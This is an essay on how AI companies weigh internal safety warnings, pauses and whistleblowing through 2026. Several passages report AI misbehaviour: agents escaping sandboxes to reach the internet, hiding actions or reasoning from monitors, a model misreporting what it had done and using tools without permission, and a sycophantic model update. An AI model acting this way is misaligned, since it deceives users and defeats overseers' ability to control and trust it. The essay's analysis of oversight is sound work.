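Vaughan argued that the managers mostly followed the rules, contrary to the popular view that they knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule. On her account, a company can't prevent such a decision simply by hiring honest managers. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected, in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, that her emphasis on culture neglects power. On the night before the launch, managers with a customer to please overruled engineers who had not accepted the risk. Boisjoly had also warned his superiors in a memo six months earlier that the seals could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order", which suggests he did not consider their condition normal.

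Vaughan has a partial answer, because Thiokol kept approving flights after that memo. The two explanations are also fairly compatible, since years of acceptance made the objection look like a sudden change of mind, and the managers then had the power to dismiss it. Perrow's criticism still matters for choosing a remedy, because better statistics would help people who have grown used to a danger but would do much less for engineers whose managers can overrule them in a private meeting.

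AI companies see warning signs often enough that they could get used to them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. After that many incidents, staff could easily come to see an agent probing a blocked connection as routine. Mowshowitz wants companies to count an incident as soon as a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. That would help, because otherwise every blocked attempt looks like proof that the safeguards work. Companies could also require approval from someone new whenever staff want to continue despite a warning sign they have already excused once.

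### Recent decisions compared

Six decisions by AI companies since 2025 differ in what the company knew and in how far a rule bound it.

| Decision | What the company knew | Who objected | Rule that applied | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases a GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good test scores and popularity with trial users | Some expert testers | None that let an unmeasured worry block a launch | Withdrawn within days |
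| OpenAI does not report a user to police, June 2025 | The user had described gun violence | Some of about a dozen staff who discussed it | Report only a credible and imminent risk of serious harm | OpenAI has loosened the rule |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra had critical hacking ability | The company gave it as its own decision | Partly the Preparedness Framework | Over |
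| Anthropic pauses riskier training, August 2026 | Its models had broken into three organisations | The company gave it as its own decision | Company discretion | Over, followed by a six-week delay to pretraining |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September 2026 | A research model had reached the internet | The company gave it as its own decision | Company discretion | Training resumed on 1 October |
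| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Worse results than its predecessor on two safety measures | Its own researchers | Company discretion | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it |

The GPT-4o update made ChatGPT sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained in May 2025 that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had only the testers' impression to weigh against numbers that favoured the release. It called the release the wrong decision and promised to let qualitative concerns block future launches even when the numbers looked good.

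An objection is much easier to defend with a measurement behind it, as the case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. These two faults do the most damage in that kind of work.

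OpenAI probably gave up less by holding back GPT-6.1 than it might seem. It had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, and it planned to train GPT-6.1's base model further instead of throwing it away. Altman told CNBC that holding back a model that wouldn't be good for users was part of the normal course of business. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) puts the delay at nearly two months. By then OpenAI was also citing the case as an example of holding a model back to meet its safety standards. Both descriptions may be accurate, but holding back a model that disappoints customers and worries researchers is an easier test of the company than holding back a dangerous model that customers love.

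The police case became public in February 2026, after an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June. Some employees took the messages as a sign of real violence and wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI's leaders decided the messages didn't meet the company's standard for contacting police, and the company only banned the account. It later told Canadian officials that it would have reported the user under its revised standard.

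In this case the leaders applied an existing rule, so the dispute was about how much evidence the rule required. "Imminent" is a high standard to meet from chat messages alone. A lower standard has risks too, because people also write about violence in fiction or in distress, and a mistaken report could bring armed police to their door. The shooting alone isn't enough to judge the old rule. One would also need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI flagged and how many of their owners hurt anyone.

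OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in August in reinforcement learning on models meant for release. The company held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, so part of the cost continues after a pause ends.

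The September pause lasted 11 days, and there is some evidence of what it achieved. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes what the company found when it set teams of agents to attack its own systems. The agents discovered unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before training resumed. It also cut the training systems off from the live internet. So r was clearly above zero, although nobody outside the company has established how far above. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times, the two groups had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

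Anthropic told TechCrunch that its six-week delay to pretraining was unrelated to any safety incident. If so, it may be the most cautious of these decisions, since most of the others came after something had gone wrong.

### Promises made in advance

Before they know what they would lose by pausing, companies can commit to pause if a model crosses a set threshold and their safeguards aren't ready. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended this in 2023. A worried employee then only has to show that the model has crossed the threshold, rather than argue about the whole value of the launch, and anyone who wants an exception has to justify it.

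On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability. Under its framework, the company then required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools, without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

But a company can usually withdraw its promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed it to pause training if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model's capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment, so Anthropic would no longer pause on its own if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone while rivals continued. The new version instead requires Anthropic to publish safety plans and report regularly on risk.

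Kaplan's argument is the small-r argument again, and it may be correct for some dangers. But Anthropic knew it would have rivals when it made the promise. A commitment that lapses when competition becomes intense gives the least protection when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic still delayed training later that year, after dropping the promise, but employees who wanted a pause could no longer point to the promise and had to persuade their leaders that pausing was wise.

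OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows a more limited exception. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but it says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. Announcing a change is better than making it quietly. Requiring three months' notice and a written explanation from the board would also make it harder to drop a rule as soon as it became inconvenient.

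OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are comprehensive, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, which is where Thiokol's engineers expected it to be.

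OpenAI's guidelines ask for premortems, recorded dissents, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that agents' records should go into storage that nobody can alter, and that training should stop if a model recognises too often that it is being tested. However, the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use or release of the finished model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so employees can't yet treat them as a firm requirement, although by November the company said it had introduced them.

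Mowshowitz would like the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes too. More vetoes prevent more mistakes but also block more good work. If three approvers judge independently and each has a 50% chance of spotting a dangerous run, at least one will stop it 87.5% of the time. If each also has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe run, they will block about 27% of safe runs. Three senior managers who all want the run to happen are unlikely to judge independently.

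### The dispute over unreleased models

In November 2026 the disagreement spread from particular launches to whether the companies should release or train more powerful models at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. In tests the models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to the people monitoring them.

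The employees disagreed on a remedy. Some thought the problems were solvable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One proposal was to keep the best models inside the companies and sell limited access through products for business, science and mathematics.

Each remedy removes a different risk. Holding back a release prevents customers from misusing the model, but it wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, in which an unreleased model did most of the damage. Only changes to training and testing can reduce that danger. Keeping models internal might even increase it if staff then used them more heavily. Business Today's *Stop training new models* also reports researchers' warnings that internal testing and use carry risks.

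Anthropic made the same point in its reply: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training, that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In their replies, neither company directly addressed the employees' fear that executives would put profit before safety, or the claim that they had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

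Mills's report draws on two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story, and is good evidence that a serious debate was going on. But the two companies have thousands of employees, and the report can't show what most of them believed. The sources also disagreed with one another, so an executive could not simply have done what "the employees" wanted. She could have asked both those who opposed a release and those who favoured it which test result would change their minds.

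Outsiders took positions before there was enough evidence to support them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes an activist who wanted the companies to "pull the plug". Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the present fears a distraction but said that the labs would have to shut down if their models proved unsafe. Under that condition, the people giving the warning have to prove that the models are unsafe.

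### Warnings that came to nothing

Most warnings are not followed by a disaster, but people remember the ones that were. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs, and withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many people have since treated the episode as a false alarm.

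Several things could explain why no disaster followed. GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much harm, or the staged release may have given people time to prepare. The harm OpenAI feared may also have arrived later than expected, since the company now investigates influence operations that use its products. The delay itself probably didn't remove much of the risk, because two graduate students published their own copy of the model in August 2019. Anyone determined to misuse it had to wait only six months. But GPT-2 was a research model with no customers waiting for it, so OpenAI lost very little by delaying it.

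In a later post on its approach to safety, OpenAI presented the caution over GPT-2 as part of an older way of thinking, in which powerful AI would arrive in a sudden leap. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, accused it of rewriting history. He said that releasing the model in stages and learning from each one was already the gradual approach that OpenAI now recommends. He worried that the company was setting up a burden of proof under which it would dismiss concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

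A good policy on delays will produce many that look unnecessary. Suppose a company receives 100 warnings, each with a 5% chance of being right, and delays every time at a cost of 1. As before, a failure would cost 50 and a delay removes 80% of the risk. The delays cost 100 and prevent losses of about 200, so the policy is worthwhile even though about 95 of the warnings would be wrong. If each warning had only a 1% chance of being right, the same delays would still cost 100 but would save only about 40, and managers would have good reason to object to them.

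Nobody can tell afterward from a single case which of these policies the company was following. A reviewer needs the estimates of p, r, L and C that the decision maker wrote down at the time for each warning, including the warnings she rejected and those that turned out to be wrong.

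## Taking a concern outside the company

When managers reject a concern or never answer it, an insider can drop it, keep arguing or take it outside the company. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organisation who can act on it. Ways of reporting outside the company differ in who hears the concern and what the insider risks.

| Route | What it can achieve | What it can cost |
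|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A confidential investigation with legal powers | Months of waiting, and perhaps no authority over a lawful danger |
| Legislator | Hearings, public questions, new laws | Political attention, with little chance of stopping a test under way |
| Journalist | Public pressure within days | Weak legal protection, and the risk that the company traces the source |
| Joint letter | Proof that colleagues agree, with the risk shared among them | Wording vague enough for everyone to sign |
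| Resignation | A costly and therefore credible signal | Income, unvested shares and access to further evidence |

In July 2024 a group of OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that the company's confidentiality agreements illegally kept staff from warning the authorities. Five senators wrote to Sam Altman about it, but according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted.

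Going to a journalist can bring faster results. Meta removed the passages allowing chatbots to have sensual conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. But a source can't control the story, and anonymity may not last. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes a report, based on one unnamed person's account, that OpenAI's security team gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, e-mail and documents, then fed it news articles to work out which employees had seen the leaked information.

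### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave it (exit) or try to change it (voice). Hirschman counted both complaints to managers and public protest as voice. Someone who resigns and then campaigns for the organisation to change uses both exit and voice.

A threat to leave gives a concern more weight only if the leaders believe it and want to keep the person. Suppose better monitoring costs $3 million, losing a researcher costs the company $2 million, and the leaders think there is a 50% chance that she will leave if they refuse. Their expected loss from refusing is $1 million, less than the cost of monitoring, so they refuse. If four such researchers make the same demand, the expected loss is $4 million and monitoring becomes cheaper. The threat is most effective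 before anyone leaves, because afterwards the company has already lost that researcher and can gain only by keeping others from following.

Raising a concern internally can also give a later resignation more weight. If an employee put her concern in writing months before she left, her colleagues can see that she gave the company a chance to act, and its press office will find it harder to call her disgruntled.

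Hirschman also warned that when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality, who would have been the most persistent critics, tend to leave first. A researcher who thinks her company may endanger everyone can stop contributing to the danger by resigning, but she will still be exposed to it. That gives her a reason to stay and object, or to keep campaigning after she leaves.

### Do people try inside first?

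People who take a concern outside the company often seem to have raised it internally first, but the evidence is thin. AIWI, the whistleblower support group, found more than 70 cases at AI and technology companies and has published 22 that concern AI safety or the frontier companies. Six of these involve named people. According to AIWI's announcement, internal channels came first in all six, but its case table records this for only four: Lukasz Krupski at Tesla, Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru at Google, and Shane Jones at Microsoft. The table lists the other two, the "Right to Warn" letter and Frances Haugen's disclosure of internal Facebook documents, as external from the start.

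AIWI's six cases can't be used to estimate how often internal channels fail, because AIWI could find only cases that had become public. Suppose staff raise 1,000 concerns internally and companies settle 990 of them. If four of the ten people whose concerns weren't settled go public, and two more people go public without trying internally first, the collection will contain the same four in six. Even if the six were a random sample, four out of six would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 22% to 96%.

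AIWI found that every named case had some effect on the company. This finding has the same weakness, because the collection would probably not include a disclosure that nobody noticed. AIWI invited the whistleblowers to comment on their case studies but did not contact the companies.

The consequences for the six varied widely. Jones still works at Microsoft. Krupski, whose reports contributed to a recall of two million vehicles, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed.

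The 16 anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026, and most reached the public through journalists. AIWI says internal channels were in every case missing, inadequate or part of the problem, but its summaries seldom record whether the source had tried them. AIWI also credits the disclosures with consequences that may have had other causes. For instance, French police raided xAI's offices within days of a Washington Post story, but police usually need longer than that to prepare a raid.

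### Two open letters

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted companies to

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism;
- create an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and watchdog groups;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after the other routes have failed.

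*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Its signatories addressed their one request to the US government.

| | Right to Warn | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Four commitments by AI companies to their staff | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research |
| Signatories | 13 | 1,134 on the first day |
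| Anonymous | 6 (46%) | 267 (24%) |
| Executives | None among the named signatories | Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, among others |
| Company response | OpenAI welcomed "rigorous debate" and made no new commitment | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

The first-day figures for the second letter come from akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a saved copy of the public list. The developer Simon Willison reported 1,324 signatures by 2 August.

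Only five of the 13 people who signed in 2024 still worked at the companies, four at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind employee, was the only one of the five to give his name. OpenAI had about 770 employees in late 2023 and was growing fast, so the four who signed were at most about 0.5% of its staff.

Andrew Trask compared first-day signatures on the 2026 letter with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn, and Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers were 546 of 5,567 employees at Anthropic (9.8%), 350 of 10,473 at OpenAI (3.3%), and 199 of 10,219 at Google and Google DeepMind (1.9%), or about 4% of the three workforces together. LinkedIn headcounts are rough and include sales and office staff, so the share among researchers could be a good deal higher.

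The number of signatures grew about a hundredfold in two years, but this may not reflect an equal increase in courage. Signing the first letter meant publicly demanding concessions from AI companies, usually the signer's own current or former employer. Anthropic employees who signed the second letter did so alongside Dario Amodei and several of the company's other founders. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI criticised the first letter for damaging trust but signed the second. These positions are consistent because the second letter revealed no confidences and didn't ask companies to let staff reveal any.

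The signatories also didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, complained that the wording was too soft for the danger. Mowshowitz partly agreed, but thought so many senior people were able to sign because the wording was soft. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes a blunter objection from the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky: "It is their company. They could just stop." The letter's answer is that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. That is a fair answer for dangers that rivals would create anyway, but not for those from a company's own badly isolated tests.

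Support for the letter among company leaders was uneven. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed it, Mark Zuckerberg said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* reports that Meta declined to comment to CNN about the letter. Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* quotes a statement in which Google promised to develop AI safely and securely but did not endorse the letter's request.

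The effect of the letters is hard to isolate. In May 2024, before the first letter appeared, OpenAI gave up its threat to take back departing employees' equity. AIWI says the case influenced later whistleblower laws, but notes that SB 1047, an earlier California bill, already contained whistleblower protections.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached 100 million people.

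Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, but did not call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* adds that he saw different faults in his two employers. He said many staff at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic had, but believed that someone less careful would build such systems first if they stopped. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies, which he thought the Hugging Face attack had made easier.

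Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He believed the company was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. The two had similar beliefs about the danger, but Coxon left while Hubinger stayed and spoke up.

Two days after the resignation, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. The coalition, which began as an informal side project, wants better safeguards and wants staff to act together when their employer neglects its safety promises. The Irish Times quotes her as asking those who remained in their jobs "how to use your leverage in staying", which is close to Hirschman's idea that people who could leave have power while they stay. It isn't clear how many members the coalition has or whether it has changed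 any company's decision.

Much else happened that month, but a good deal of it was already under way.

| After the resignation | What had happened before it |
|---|---|
| AI workers urge executives to pause development | Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been meeting since the Hugging Face disclosure in July |
| 12 September: Amodei publishes an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis support it | Amodei had signed the July letter, and Altman had said that the pace might have to change |
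| 15 September: senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal are pressing for a vote on their AI bill | They had already drawn up the bill |
| Late September: Senator Chuck Grassley tries to speed a whistleblower bill through the Senate | He had introduced it in May 2025 |

Coxon said that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had deepened his fears. His resignation and the reactions to it therefore share a cause, and some of these events might well have happened without him, perhaps a few weeks later. The evidence that he influenced other staff is stronger. Mishkin addressed people who were wondering if they, too, should leave, and one Anthropic employee wrote that he had taken "the group chat public". Many insiders already had the same worry, and he seems to have brought it to a much larger audience and determined when that happened.

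*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes the push in Congress by Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat. Hawley and the independent senator Bernie Sanders were among those who called for investigations. In November the Democrats won both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats and outside groups want the new Congress to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and that House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus. Most of this is still at the planning stage. The election also gave lawmakers a political reason to act, since more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

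### The law in December 2026

No single federal law protects all private-sector whistleblowers. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, they depend on a mix of state laws, court doctrines and rules for particular industries. The laws below matter most to AI insiders.

| Law | Who | Which disclosures | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | A suspected breach of any law | Government, or someone at the company with authority over the matter | Damages, legal fees |
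| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues able to investigate | Court orders, legal fees |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, some contractors | A suspected breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
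| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act, among other EU laws | Internal channels, authorities and, under conditions, the public | Compensation and other remedies under national law |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees, contractors | Breaches of federal AI law, security vulnerabilities, substantial and specific dangers | The company or the federal government | Double back pay, legal fees |

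SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees covered by the law. Each month, the company must update the person who made a report on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

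These duties are useful, but the company may not owe them to a product manager who discovers the same danger. If a covered employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. This helps employees because motives are hard to establish. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of an executive who lost her job at OpenAI after opposing its planned erotica feature. She denies the company's stated reason, and outsiders have almost no way to tell who is right.

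New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower section, but it will still help insiders. It requires large developers to publish safety rules and report serious incidents, and section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects an employee who reports a breach.

The EU's whistleblower directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. If a worker shows that she made a report and was then mistreated, her employer has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. The directive also protects some people who go to the press, for instance if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. It works through the laws of EU member states, so an engineer employed in San Francisco probably can't rely on it.

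The federal bill would fill the largest gap. It would also override confidentiality agreements that forbid such reports and let whistleblowers go to court even if they had signed an arbitration clause. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described it as pending on 5 November. Grassley had tried to pass it by unanimous consent in September. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating at the end of November. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 must be reintroduced.

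The bill offers whistleblowers no financial rewards. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looked at whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and concluded that programmes work better with financial rewards, protection and anonymous reporting. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million, and its rules forbid companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it. But its awards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year, according to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Debevoise. An AI insider could use this route only if the concern was also a securities matter, for example if the company had misled investors about its safeguards.

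### A serious danger that breaks no law

Suppose an evaluation engineer learns that a test that is supposed to be sealed can reach the internet through a hospital's network. She thinks an agent that escaped could shut down the hospital's computers and that about ten patients might die. Her manager refuses to postpone the test. No law forbids the test, and the company's published safety framework doesn't mention tests of this kind. She writes to the state attorney general, and the company fires her.

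| Where she works | Does the law protect her? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not | Nobody has broken a law, and ten deaths are below SB 53's threshold |
| New York | Probably | The danger to public safety is substantial and specific |
| EU, having written to the authority there | Uncertain | The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market |
| Anywhere in the US, if the federal bill passes | Probably | The bill covers substantial and specific dangers |

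Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the only state whose law covers concerns other than illegal conduct. That seems too strong, because Bullock and Arnold (2025) quote a similar Illinois provision in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*.

Small changes to the facts would alter the answer in California. If she feared that the agent would shut down several hospitals and kill 60 people, SB 53 would probably protect her. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If the company had promised in its framework to isolate every test, breaking that promise would break the law, and she could report it however few people were at risk. This helps employees of companies that make firm promises, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Bullock and Arnold made this objection to an earlier proposal to protect only people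 who reported a breach of company policy.

None of the three American state laws in the table above would clearly protect her if she told a journalist instead. They would also do little to protect someone in Coxon's position. He warned the public rather than an official, and a general fear that AI will kill everyone is probably not "specific" enough for laws written with a particular hazard in mind.

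### Objections to going outside

Companies have legitimate secrets to protect. A description of an unrepaired flaw could help an attacker, and details of a training method could help a competitor. Bullock and Arnold suggest a secure government hotline, with rules for who may see a report, so that officials can learn about a danger without product details reaching the whole industry. A 2016 federal law already protects people from liability under trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of law. This protection doesn't cover the hospital engineer, because she doesn't suspect a breach. She can reduce the risk by reporting that the test isn't isolated and leaving out how to exploit the flaw.

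Another objection, often true, is that the people who speak publicly don't represent their colleagues. About 96% of the staff in Trask's count had not signed the July letter on its first day, and we can't tell how many of them disagreed, hadn't heard of it or preferred not to sign anything. The objection matters a lot when someone claims that insiders in general are afraid, but much less when the claim is that a particular monitor was switched off, since one accurate witness is enough and an investigator can check the logs.

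Critics also suspect that warnings serve as advertising, because a machine that might end the world sounds powerful to buyers. A related charge is that large companies want rules that would keep smaller rivals out. The Next Web treats that motive as unproven. Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt and said that many executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private.

One way to judge whether a warning is promotional is to ask what the speaker risked by giving it. Daniel Kokotajlo risked equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth to keep his right to criticise OpenAI, so it is unlikely that he was trying to promote the company. An executive who asks the government to prepare for a slowdown that may never come risks very little, so promotion is harder to rule out as a motive. Even then, a warning can be sincere and also help sales. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic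 has no plan for the problem, however, seems unlikely to help sales.
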